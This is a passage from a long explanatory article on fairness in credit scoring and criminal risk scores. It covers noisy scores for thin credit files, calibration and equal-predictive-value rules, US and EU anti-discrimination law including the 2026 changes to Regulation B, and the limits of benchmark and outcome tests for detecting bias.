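The contents of the credit files mattered much more. VantageScore had an AUC of 72% for people with one or two accounts on file and 85% for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less informative for people with a serious past default, and these people were more common among minority applicants. Differences in the number of accounts, length of history, past defaults and types of loan explained about half of the gap in AUC (46% to 53%). Most of the rest came from people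 with clean records. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict in the disadvantaged groups, but their evidence is only suggestive.

Thin credit files can also lower the score itself. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Blattner worked, lenders prefer more data to less, and one missed payment from years ago can badly damage a short record.

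A careful lender that knows a group's scores are noisy ends up doing something similar to policy 3. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender combines its evidence about an applicant with the average for the applicant's group. With one piece of evidence, the lender's estimate is

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average, where w = h / (h + h₀).

Here h is one divided by the variance of the noise in the signal, and h₀ is one divided by the variance of true risk within the group. The model measures risk in log odds. More noise makes w smaller and moves everyone's estimate closer to the group average.

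Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. If a lender gave other applicants' scores a weight of 50%, it would give minority applicants' scores a weight of 17%, all else equal. Good minority applicants would then look much like average ones, and the lender could refuse many of the good ones without applying a double standard. The study found no clear sign of a double standard, since minority and other borrowers whom lenders had only just approved defaulted at about the same rate.

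### When more data helps

Better information spreads a group's estimated risks further from the average. If the lender knows only that B's average risk is 48%, it refuses everyone in B. Once it learns their true risks, it approves 300 of them. But if it knows only that A's average is 30%, it approves everyone in A, and it refuses 300 of them once it learns their true risks.

More data can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose the lender has no information about the applicants, not even which group they belong to, and assigns all 2,000 of them the overall default rate of 39%. It approves everyone. If it then learned their true risks, A would lose 300 loans and B would lose 700. The lender's decisions become more accurate in all of these cases, but the number of loans to B rises only in the first. Some members of a group may also gain while others lose. If the redlining lender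 switched to true risks, 140 members of B would gain loans and 40 would lose them.

Blattner and Nelson simulated what would happen if credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else, with no change in anyone's actual risk. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing roughly half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from lenders refusing fewer people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. The same improvement in precision for low-income applicants raised their approval rate by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders also made fewer mistaken approvals. These estimates come from a model with perfect competition between lenders, and the data behind the low-income estimate are weaker.

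Other evidence suggests that more data could widen the gap in average scores. *Credit Access in the United States* reports that among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of black Americans and 47% of white Americans fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years. A score that fully reflected this difference would be even lower for black Americans on average. The paper also cites research by Fuster and colleagues, which found that more information about people's accounts would have widened the gap. Yet among people who didn't fall behind, black Americans' scores were already 71 points lower than white Americans' scores.

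Both studies can be right. A score that lacks information and ignores group membership pulls everyone towards the population average, so it understates the risk of the group with the higher default rate. Blattner and Nelson show in simulations that noise alone can make one group default more often at the same score. Better information could therefore lower a group's average score while making its good borrowers easier to identify. Approvals might rise or fall, depending on the lender's cut-off.

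Sometimes the missing data doesn't exist yet. Blattner and Nelson warn that people who can't borrow have less chance to build a credit record, so a thin file can lead to loan refusals that keep it thin. *Credit Access in the United States* suggests that missed payments in early adulthood may start this cycle. A better model won't break the cycle, but giving people more chances to build a record might.

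### Coarse categories

Judges often see a label such as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a probability. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that such labels can be calibrated even if the decision maker assigned them by a different standard in each group. The lender in the running example could do it like this:

| Label | Members of A | Members of B | Default rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
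| Low | 400 with a 10% risk | 100 with a 10% risk | 10% |
| Medium | 300 with a 30% risk | 150 with a 30% risk | 30% |
| High | 200 with a 50% risk and 100 with a 70% risk | 50 with a 30% risk, 400 with a 50% risk and 300 with a 70% risk | 57% |

These labels are perfectly calibrated. But if the lender refuses everyone labelled "high", it refuses 50 members of B with a 30% risk and approves all 300 members of A with the same risk. If it moved those 50 people to "medium", where they belong, the default rate among people labelled "high" would be 57% in A and 59% in B. Correcting the rigged labels would therefore make them fail the calibration check.

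A small failure of this kind is therefore not worrying in itself. But Corbett-Davies and Goel note that honest rounding can't shift a group by more than one category, because everyone in a category is riskier than everyone in the category below. The two-point gap between men and women on COMPAS is too large for rounding to explain.

### Equal predictive values as a constraint

When the only labels are "approve" and "refuse", calibration means equal predictive values across groups, a condition that policy 1 fails. The redlining lender meets it exactly. In each group, the default rate is 54% among the people it refuses and 24% among those it approves.

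A regulator who wanted equal predictive values anyway would need a more complicated rule. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) prove in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that a single threshold for all groups cannot guarantee them, even if the scores are calibrated. Separate thresholds can often equalise the default rates among refused applicants or among approved ones, but not always both.

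They suggest deferring some cases to another process, ideally a more accurate one. If the decision maker defers the right cases, the predictive values and both error rates can be equal across groups for the remaining cases. In the running example, one version of this method leaves the lender with 600 members of each group, with the same mix of risks in both. It defers 400 members of A, all with a risk of 10% or 30%, and 400 members of B, all with a risk of 50% or 70%. Many of the deferred cases are the easiest to decide. Whoever decides them also faces the original problem, because the impossibility results still apply to the whole process.

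An algorithm published in February 2026 finds the best rule that decides every case. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, work with two numbers, which in lending are p, the share of refused applicants who would default, and q, the share of approved applicants who would. If a group has base rate π and the lender refuses a share μ of its members, then

π = μp + (1 − μ)q.

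The algorithm first finds all the pairs (p, q) possible in each group. For a given refusal rate, a threshold rule gives the highest p and the lowest q, if the lender may draw lots among people exactly at the threshold. Mixing the threshold rule with random refusals brings both numbers closer to the base rate. A rule with equal predictive values must use a pair that is possible in every group. Benger and Ligett prove that the best such pair lies on the edge of the region where the groups' possible pairs overlap, so the algorithm needs to search only that edge.

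In the running example, the best pair is p = 58.6% and q = 23.3%, which policy 1 already achieves in B. Decisions in B stay the same, but the lender has to deliberately make worse decisions in A. For instance, it could draw lots to refuse 81 of the 100 members with a 70% risk and 108 of the 200 with a 50% risk. It would then lend to the other 111, even though it refuses everyone in B with those risks. This costs the lender about $74,000. Another rule with equal predictive values costs only about $9,000 more, but it refuses two thirds of the members of B with a 30% risk and only a ninth of the members of A with the same risk.

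Benger and Ligett also tried the algorithm on credit-score data for black and white Americans:

| | Most accurate rule, white | Most accurate rule, black | Equal predictive values, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who repay | 91% | 79% | 91% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 20% | 13% | 23% |

Overall accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 86.8%. But the equation above, applied to repayment and approval rates, implies that the lender would approve fewer black applicants than before. More of the black applicants it refused would also have repaid.

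The lender would need to know every applicant's race to follow this rule, and a threshold alone couldn't produce the required decisions for white applicants. With several groups, there may be no suitable rule. Suppose the lender in the running example also had a third group of applicants, all with risks between 60% and 90%. However it divided them, at least 60% of those it approved and at least 60% of those it refused would default. In group A, which has a base rate of 30%, at least one of those two figures must be 30% or lower.

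## Disparate treatment in law: may a score use race or sex?

US law forbids lenders from using a rule like Benger and Ligett's, which depends on each applicant's race. It also blocks some changes that would make scores more accurate. The extent of these limits depends on who is deciding, because governments, lenders and employers must follow different rules.

### What a claimant has to prove

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution binds public bodies such as courts and police forces. If a rule openly sorts people by race or sex, the government must justify it, and a claimant doesn't need to prove hostility. Judges require a stronger justification for race (a compelling purpose and a rule narrowly tailored to it) than for sex (an important purpose and a substantial connection to it).

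If a rule is neutral on its face, the claimant must prove a discriminatory purpose. The leading case, *Washington v. Davis* (1976), concerned a verbal test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., which black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this difference alone did not make the test unconstitutional. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), it added that officials don't violate the clause merely by knowing that a rule will hurt a group; they must have chosen the rule at least partly because it would. A court could therefore adopt a risk score knowing that it would detain a larger share of black defendants, and that knowledge alone would not make the policy unconstitutional.

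The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, called Regulation B. Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a credit-scoring system may include age, as long as age doesn't count against elderly applicants. The system may not include any other protected trait, however well that trait predicts default.

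Accuracy is also no defence under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main statute for employment. The Los Angeles water and power department used to make women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true but still found the practice unlawful, because many women don't live as long as the average man.

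Congress went further in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bars employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. State employment agencies had been converting scores on a federal aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group, so applicants from different groups could have the same reported score but different raw scores. Singh and colleagues cite the ban as a reason for restricting their method to a single threshold, and they read the lending statute the same way.

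Leaving disparate impact aside, the rules apply to three kinds of policy roughly like this:

| Policy | Government (Equal Protection Clause) | Lender (ECOA) | Employer's test (Title VII) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind score, single threshold | Lawful unless officials adopted it to disadvantage a group | Lawful unless the lender chose its variables as stand-ins for a protected trait | Lawful unless the employer adopted it to disadvantage a group |
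| Score that uses race or sex, single threshold | Needs a strong justification, especially for race | Unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Group-specific thresholds | Needs a strong justification, especially for race | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions | Expressly unlawful |

In the running example, policy 1 is lawful if the lender estimated risk using only income and credit history, but unlawful if it also used group membership, even though equally risky people in both groups get the same decision. Policy 2 is unlawful because the cut-off depends on the applicant's group. Policy 3 has a single cut-off, but the lender uses group membership to decide whose records to ignore. A member of B with a 50% risk would have got the loan if she had been a member of A.

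The lender that scores people by neighbourhood is harder to judge because its formula doesn't include any group. Under the CFPB commentary, a neutral criterion breaks the law if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait. This covers a lender that redlines deliberately but not one whose inexperienced designer forgets to include income, although both refuse exactly the same applicants.

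### Disparate impact

A disparate impact claim could also be brought against the forgetful lender, because it requires no proof of purpose. The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for most of its better jobs. In that state, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. The company couldn't show that its requirements were related to job performance, so the Supreme Court held that they violated Title VII, whatever the company had intended.

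A claim of this kind now usually has three steps. The claimant first shows that a practice harms one group more than others. The employer or lender then answers that the business needs the practice. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the business about as well and harm the group less.

To get past the opening step, analysts often compare selection rates. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below four fifths as suspicious. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices while missing some that deserve scrutiny. Three of the lender's possible policies compare as follows:

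| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Lender's loss compared with policy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood score | 80% | 20% | 25% | $200,000 |
| Policy 1 | 70% | 30% | 43% | |
| Policy 2 | 70% | 70% | 100% | $200,000 |

Policy 1 falls far below four fifths, but the lender has a good defence because it refuses only people whose loans would lose money on average. The neighbourhood lender has no such defence, since it could switch to individual risk scores, approve more members of B and make more money. Disparate impact doctrine works best in cases like the neighbourhood lender's, where a careless method hurts both the applicants and the business. It is poorly suited to achieving policy 2, which would reduce the disparity but cost the lender money and require disparate treatment.

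### When leaving out sex makes a score less accurate

COMPAS scores in Broward County overstated women's risk relative to men's, and the obvious fix is to include sex in the model. Suppose that among defendants with a certain criminal record, 60% of the men and 45% of the women would reoffend, and that 80% of these defendants are men. A score that ignores sex would give them all a risk of 57%, which is 3 points too low for the men and 12 points too high for the women. A judge who detains anyone with a risk of 50% or more would detain everyone with this record. If the score included sex, the judge would release the women and still detain the men, and a man could object that he is in jail because he is male.

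The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the law with arrest figures. Police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of young women. The Court struck the law down because it found the link between being male and driving drunk too weak to justify the rule. So even a real, elevenfold difference in averages may not be enough to justify a rule based on sex. But the Oklahoma law treated all young men alike, whereas a risk score adds sex to a list of facts about the individual. The Supreme Court has not clearly settled whether that distinction matters.

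In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known decision on a risk score, the Wisconsin Supreme Court avoided the question. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS scores. He argued, among other things, that the use of a score that took account of gender violated his right to due process. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that men reoffend more often, so a tool that ignores gender will misclassify both men and women, and using gender serves accuracy rather than a discriminatory purpose. It also found that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge actually relied on gender.

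The ruling is narrow because Loomis brought no equal protection claim, so the court didn't apply the test from *Craig*. The court also accepted the argument from accuracy without evidence on how COMPAS performed in Wisconsin, where nobody had yet completed a validation study, and it said it couldn't judge the research on the tool.

The court also did not find out how COMPAS used gender, because the developer treated the formula as a trade secret and the two sides disagreed. Loomis said gender was a factor in the score. The state said everyone took the same assessment, and COMPAS then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same sex. If the state was right, the court's reasoning has a serious gap. Ranking people within their own sex would put about a tenth of the women and a tenth of the men at each of the ten scores. Women and men could then have equal reoffending rates at every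 score only if they reoffended at the same overall rate, and they don't. So norming alone would use gender in a way that prevents calibration. Congress banned much the same operation for job tests in 1991.

*Loomis* doesn't allow a judge to apply a threshold rule to COMPAS scores either. The court held that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and reports containing the scores must carry warnings, including one that some studies suggest COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. These limits apply to sentencing, and the ruling doesn't settle how courts may use scores for bail.

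### The case for using protected traits to build a score

Several legal scholars think the ban on using protected traits is less sensible, or less strict, than most lawyers assume. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, note that nearly every input to a criminal risk score is correlated with race. A model that excludes race can still penalize people for it indirectly, through variables such as employment or prior arrests. Excluding every correlated variable would leave almost nothing to predict with.

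They propose two remedies, both of which use race to build the model but not to score a person. One is to estimate the effects of all the variables together, including race, and then score everyone using the same average value for race. The other is to estimate the model on white people alone and apply it to everyone.

In a small example separate from the main one, a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 200 rent their homes, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 800 rent. It knows nothing else about them.

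| | Owners | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in A | 13% | 33% |
| Default rate in B | 23% | 43% |
| Score that ignores group | 15% | 41% |
| Score with everyone given the average group | 18% | 38% |
| Score estimated on A alone | 13% | 33% |

Within each group, renting raises the default rate by 20 points. The ordinary blind score, which ignores group membership, adds 26 points for renting because a renter also probably belongs to B. Yang and Dobbie call the extra 6 points a proxy effect, and both of their methods remove it. With a 40% cut-off, the lender would refuse all the renters under the blind score and approve them all under either of these methods.

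In this sense, the proposed scores depend less on race than a score that simply omits it. Two people with the same record get the same score, and neither is rated a higher risk because of their racial group. Yang and Dobbie argue that this respects the principle behind equal protection better than common practice does. When they tested their two methods on data from New York City's pretrial system, both substantially reduced the number of black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms.

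These methods make scores less accurate. In the example, 41% of renters default, so a score of 38% or 33% is too low for them as a whole. Both scores are even further below the 43% rate among renters in B, whose loans would lose the lender money on average. The methods also don't fix the problem with women's scores. A model that uses the average value of sex for everyone still overstates women's risk and understates men's, because it deliberately removes the direct effect of sex along with the proxy effects.

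Hellman would allow the trait a larger role. She argues that using a racial classification is only sometimes disparate treatment, and that an algorithm may use race to choose which other facts to consider. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones. Suppose it raises the risk from 20% to 40% for white defendants and leaves it at 30% for black defendants, that the two groups are the same size, and that half of each has unstable housing. A model that ignores race assigns a 35% risk to everyone with unstable housing. A judge who detains everyone above 33% would then detain black defendants with unstable housing, whose actual risk is 30%. With a separate "track" for each race, the judge would release them and still detain the white defendants with a 40% risk.

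Hellman distinguishes such tracks from separate thresholds, since everyone still faces the same cut-off. Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, ask whether the two differ morally. In terms of risk they clearly do, because tracks improve the estimate without changing the standard. The difference is harder to see for a white defendant with unstable housing who would go free if he were black and otherwise identical. The claim that unstable housing is less predictive for black defendants is also a generalisation about race.

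In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Talia Gillis, another legal scholar, concluded that regulators should examine a model's outcomes instead of its inputs. She used mortgage data to simulate algorithmic pricing, and argued that a flexible model can reconstruct a protected trait from other variables even when its designers leave the trait out. Her criticism extends to statistical methods of neutralising a trait, so it is partly an objection to Yang and Dobbie as well. Fagan (2025) gives the example of a lender that ignores race but refuses people because of the high school they attended.

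Giving a model the protected trait doesn't always help the group the law protects. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, doing so would have raised approvals for women but lowered them for black applicants. Anyone who defends using sex solely because it improves accuracy has to either accept the same argument for race or explain why it doesn't apply.

### Objections after the Harvard ruling

In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. It ruled that universities may not use race as a "negative" or as a stereotype, and that their goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." The case was about universities, but its reasoning makes the use of race in a public risk score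 harder to defend.

The rule against stereotypes is the biggest obstacle to using race in a score. A score that adds points because a defendant is black uses race to predict behaviour, which is close to what the Court meant by a stereotype, even if the prediction improves. Separate tracks don't add points for race itself, but they still make the meaning of a person's record depend on race. Most risk scores are also mechanical by design, and the Court had shown its dislike of mechanical rules in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), when it struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants 20 extra points.

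The objection about vague goals is much weaker here, since anyone can measure whether a score predicts rearrest. This might help a government defend using sex, for which the legal test is easier to meet. For race, the government would still have to show that better prediction is a compelling purpose and that no race-neutral method would do nearly as well.

Yang and Dobbie's scores have a better chance of being lawful, because nobody's score changes with their race. A critic could reply that officials would adopt the scores to change the racial make-up of the people they detain, and so would have a racial purpose. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues against assuming that every model built with attention to race is disparate treatment that needs an affirmative-action defence. That seems right for checking a model or removing a flaw from it. If a designer only measures error rates by race, no applicant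 gets a different decision because of their own race. It is less clear whether there is disparate treatment when the designer uses those measurements to choose the model.

### How lenders test their models

Lenders deal with this boundary every day. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US financial institutions look for discrimination in their models. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a team dedicated to this work. The interviews took place before the CFPB changed its rule on disparate impact.

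To guard against disparate treatment, the teams review a model's variables one by one. They exclude protected traits, look for variables that correlate strongly with one, and ask whether each variable is intuitively connected to creditworthiness. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. As Gillis would expect, this review catches an obvious stand-in for a protected trait more easily than a combination of harmless-looking variables.

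Lenders also test for disparate impact in models that decide who gets a loan or at what price. They compare approval rates or average scores between groups, but there is no agreed measure or cut-off. Since lenders usually don't know their customers' race, they estimate it from surnames and addresses. One lawyer's institution instead compares the model's predicted default rate for each group with the group's historical rate, and treats a match as a sign of low legal risk. This is a much weaker test than calibration. Policy 3 and the neighbourhood score would both pass it, because each group's average score equals its base rate.

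If a team finds a disparity, it usually looks for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. Several considered this obsolete for complex models, where the remaining variables often carry the same information as the one removed. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and pick the one with the smallest disparity among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

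Many lenders also keep data on race away from the people who build the models. A separate team runs the tests, and at some lenders the builders can't see the results. One engineer said they would be told to change the model, without knowing how. Another institution gives its builders an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can run it, in case they use it to infer the protected data.

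These walls come from a belief that any use of protected data in building a model risks disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree, but they found that this belief keeps many lenders from using the more effective methods in the research literature. As a compromise, some lenders vary the model's design without using race, then use data on race only to choose among the finished models. Lawyers at one firm were comfortable with this. The logic is close to Yang and Dobbie's, since race influences the choice of model but not the treatment of any individual under it.

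A lender that finds a fairer model may not use it. The business side decides, and some lenders accept no loss of performance. One interviewee thought this was inconsistent, because lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it. Other firms focus on documenting a justification for their existing model. One lawyer's firm often didn't test conventional models, because it was confident it could defend them as standard practice.

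Interviewees said that examinations by regulators motivated them far more than lawsuits did, and a lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The sample isn't representative and included nobody from smaller institutions. People who run compliance programmes may also make them sound better than they are, but the lawyer's comment doesn't do that. It suggests that the amount of testing will depend on what regulators demand.

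### The rules in December 2026

Federal regulators now demand much less. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Black and colleagues, the CFPB had already written in a memo that it would stop pursuing bias cases based only on statistics. But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so mortgage lenders can still face them.

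The law has changed most under ECOA. For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. The CFPB removed it in a rule issued on April 22, 2026, stating that the act doesn't provide for the test. Its main argument is that ECOA lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. But a 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act prohibits disparate impact, though Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does.

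Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., in May. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21, and that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit on October 29.

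The same rule narrows an exception that resembled policy 2. ECOA lets lenders set up special programmes for people who would otherwise not get credit. Until recently, a programme could be limited to people of a particular race or sex, but for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

States can still apply their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that its model harmed black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at the college they had attended, which works the same way as the neighbourhood score. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover lending, among other areas. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that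 has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected traits.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats predicting crime differently from predicting default. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that predict whether an individual will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts directly linked to criminal activity. It is hard to say whether the ban covers a tool like COMPAS, which relies largely on criminal history.

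Credit scoring remains legal in the EU, but the AI Act classifies it as high-risk unless its purpose is to detect fraud. This classification brings duties to check data quality, keep records and provide for human oversight. The act originally set August 2, 2026, as their starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

The act also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Many American lenders lack such clear permission. The permission doesn't cover using statistical differences between groups to justify treating individuals differently. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate actuarial data.

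## Comparing decision rates and success rates: the benchmark and outcome tests

A lender with a written formula can show an auditor its threshold, but most loan officers, judges and police officers decide case by case and never write down the level of risk at which they refuse a loan, detain a defendant or search someone. The auditor has to infer that level from their decisions and the outcomes. Researchers usually start by comparing how often each group receives the decision, or how often the decisions about each group turn out well.

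### The benchmark test

A benchmark test compares how often each group receives a decision. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) reports that 80% of the drivers whom Maryland state police searched on I-95 between January 1995 and September 1996 were black, although black drivers made up 18% of the traffic.

Either a double standard or a difference in risk could produce such a gap. To rule out a difference in risk, an analyst would have to compare drivers who gave officers equal grounds for suspicion, but nobody has a count of those drivers. Researchers call this the denominator problem. Simoiu and colleagues list some of the substitutes that police researchers have tried, including residents, licensed drivers, arrestees, and drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes (a rough sample of who is on the road), but none of these captures what officers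 saw when they looked at a driver.

The more common approach is regression, which compares people with similar recorded characteristics. A well-known study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston did this for mortgages in the early 1990s. According to *What We Know About Mortgage Lending Discrimination in America*, by the US housing department (HUD), the study found that lenders were about 80% more likely to refuse a black or Hispanic applicant than a white one, after controlling for characteristics of the applicant, property and loan.

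A remaining gap may reflect features missing from the data rather than a double standard. Knowles and colleagues mention an Illinois police manual that listed tinted windows, lawyers' business cards and religious items meant to divert suspicion as signs for officers to look for. Few datasets of traffic stops record any of these. If such a feature is more common in one group and the regression omits it, the estimated difference between groups will include the feature's effect.

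The running example shows how this happens. Under policy 1, the lender approves 70% of A and 30% of B. Suppose an analyst can't see anyone's risk but knows whether each applicant lives in North or South, the two areas in the redlining example. Policy 1 approves 82.5% of A and 80% of B in the North, and 20% of A and 17.5% of B in the South. Controlling for area shrinks the gap from 40 points to 2.5, but the analyst would still report a small bias against B when there is none.

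### Controlling for too much

The same analyst, controlling for area, would find no gap in the records of the redlining lender, which approves everyone in the North and nobody in the South. Most members of B live in the South, but the lender treats the two groups identically within each area. Jung and colleagues point out that a study of real redlining that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

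They call this included-variable bias, a term from Ian Ayres. His example is the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. A regression that controlled for high school completion would probably have shown a smaller racial gap in hiring, but the court had to judge the diploma requirement itself.

Some controls are obviously wrong, such as the pitch of someone's voice in a study of sex discrimination. It is harder to decide whether to control for neighbourhood, because it may help predict risk. Controlling for it gave the analyst a more accurate picture of policy 1 but completely hid the redlining lender's discrimination, even though the applicants were the same. Ayres suggested keeping such variables but capping their effect at a level the decision maker could justify. Jung and colleagues reply that a particular cap is hard to determine and defend.

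### Becker's outcome test

Becker (1993), in his *Nobel Lecture*, objected to studies that compare how often banks reject similar minority and white applicants. He said the correct procedure is to check whether loans to minorities are more profitable than loans to whites. A bank that discriminates will accept white applicants who are barely profitable and turn down black applicants who would be just as profitable, so its loans to black borrowers should earn more.

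This is the outcome test, which compares how often decisions turn out well in each group. The reasoning behind it is about marginal cases, people whose risk lies exactly at the decision maker's threshold. By definition, their outcome rate equals the threshold for their group:

Pr(Y = 1 | r(X) = t_g, G = g) = t_g.

If decision-makers apply the same standard to every group, marginal cases must turn out well equally often in each group, even if the groups differ in other ways. If marginal borrowers default 30% of the time in one group and 50% in another, the lender is stricter with the first. For police searches, researchers compare hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers need less suspicion to search its members.

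The outcome test requires very little information. An analyst doesn't need to know what the officer saw, or anything about the drivers whom police didn't search. Selective labels don't prevent its use either, because it uses only people whose outcomes are observed.

Unfortunately, the records don't mark which cases were marginal. Most studies compare averages over everybody on one side of the threshold instead. For a lender, the average repayment rate in group g is

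1 − E[r(X) | r(X) < t_g, G = g],

and this depends on how the group's members are spread below the threshold as well as on the threshold itself. Becker's argument starts with marginal applicants and ends with average profits, and the second doesn't follow from the first.

Many studies also compare repayment instead of profit, which leaves out the price of the loan. Suppose the lender charged members of B an extra $1,500 for the same loan without changing their risk. It would earn $3,500 on a good loan to them and still lose $3,000 on a bad one, so its break-even risk for B would rise from 40% to 54%. It would then approve the same people as under policy 2, and anyone who looked only at repayment would conclude that it was being generous to B.

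The redlining lender also passes the outcome test, because its borrowers default equally often in both groups. An analyst who ran this test and a benchmark test that controls for area would find no evidence of discrimination in either.

### Infra-marginality

Two groups can face the same threshold and still differ in the average risk of the people past it. This problem is called infra-marginality. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, each group has two types of driver that are easy to tell apart. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, so they find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. Under the outcome test, this difference indicates bias against black drivers, even though the officers apply the same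 threshold to everyone.

The same problem arises with the invented lender. The last row of the table adds a policy that openly favours A, refusing its members only at a risk of 60% or more but refusing members of B at 40% or more.

| | Approved, A | Approved, B | Borrowers who repay, A | Borrowers who repay, B | Who faces the stricter threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 70% | 30% | 81.4% | 76.7% | Nobody |
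| Policy 2 | 70% | 70% | 81.4% | 61.4% | A |
| Policy favouring A | 90% | 30% | 74.4% | 76.7% | B |

Policy 1 is not biased against either group, although its approval rates point to bias against B and its repayment rates point to bias against A. A's borrowers repay more often because 400 of the 700 have a risk of only 10%, compared with 100 of the 300 in B, not because they had to meet a stricter standard.

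Under policy 2, the benchmark test finds no disparity because the approval rates are equal, while the outcome test correctly shows that A faces the stricter standard. The outcome test also gets the direction right for the policy that favours A, but the repayment rates differ by only 2.3 points even though the thresholds differ by 20. With 900 borrowers in one group and 300 in the other, chance could easily produce a difference that small. The size of the gap in repayment rates is therefore a poor guide to how far apart the thresholds are.

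One might hope that the tests can at least be trusted when they agree. Simoiu and colleagues construct a case in which they can't:

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Search rate | 71% | 64% |
| Hit rate | 39% | 44% |
| Thresholds, first possibility | 30% | 35% |
| Thresholds, second possibility | 30% | 25% |

Police search red drivers more often, and those searches succeed less often, so both tests indicate bias against red drivers. That conclusion is correct if the thresholds are those in the third row. But the thresholds in the last row can produce the same search and hit rates, even though blue drivers face the lower threshold there. This is possible because blue drivers' risks are more spread out in the last row, so officers can more easily tell the guilty from the innocent.

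This can happen in ordinary situations. Innocent people who expect the police to mistreat them may act nervously and look guilty, or one group may be better at hiding things. Simoiu and colleagues concluded from their North Carolina data that infra-marginality makes the outcome test misleading in practice as well.

### Mortgage defaults

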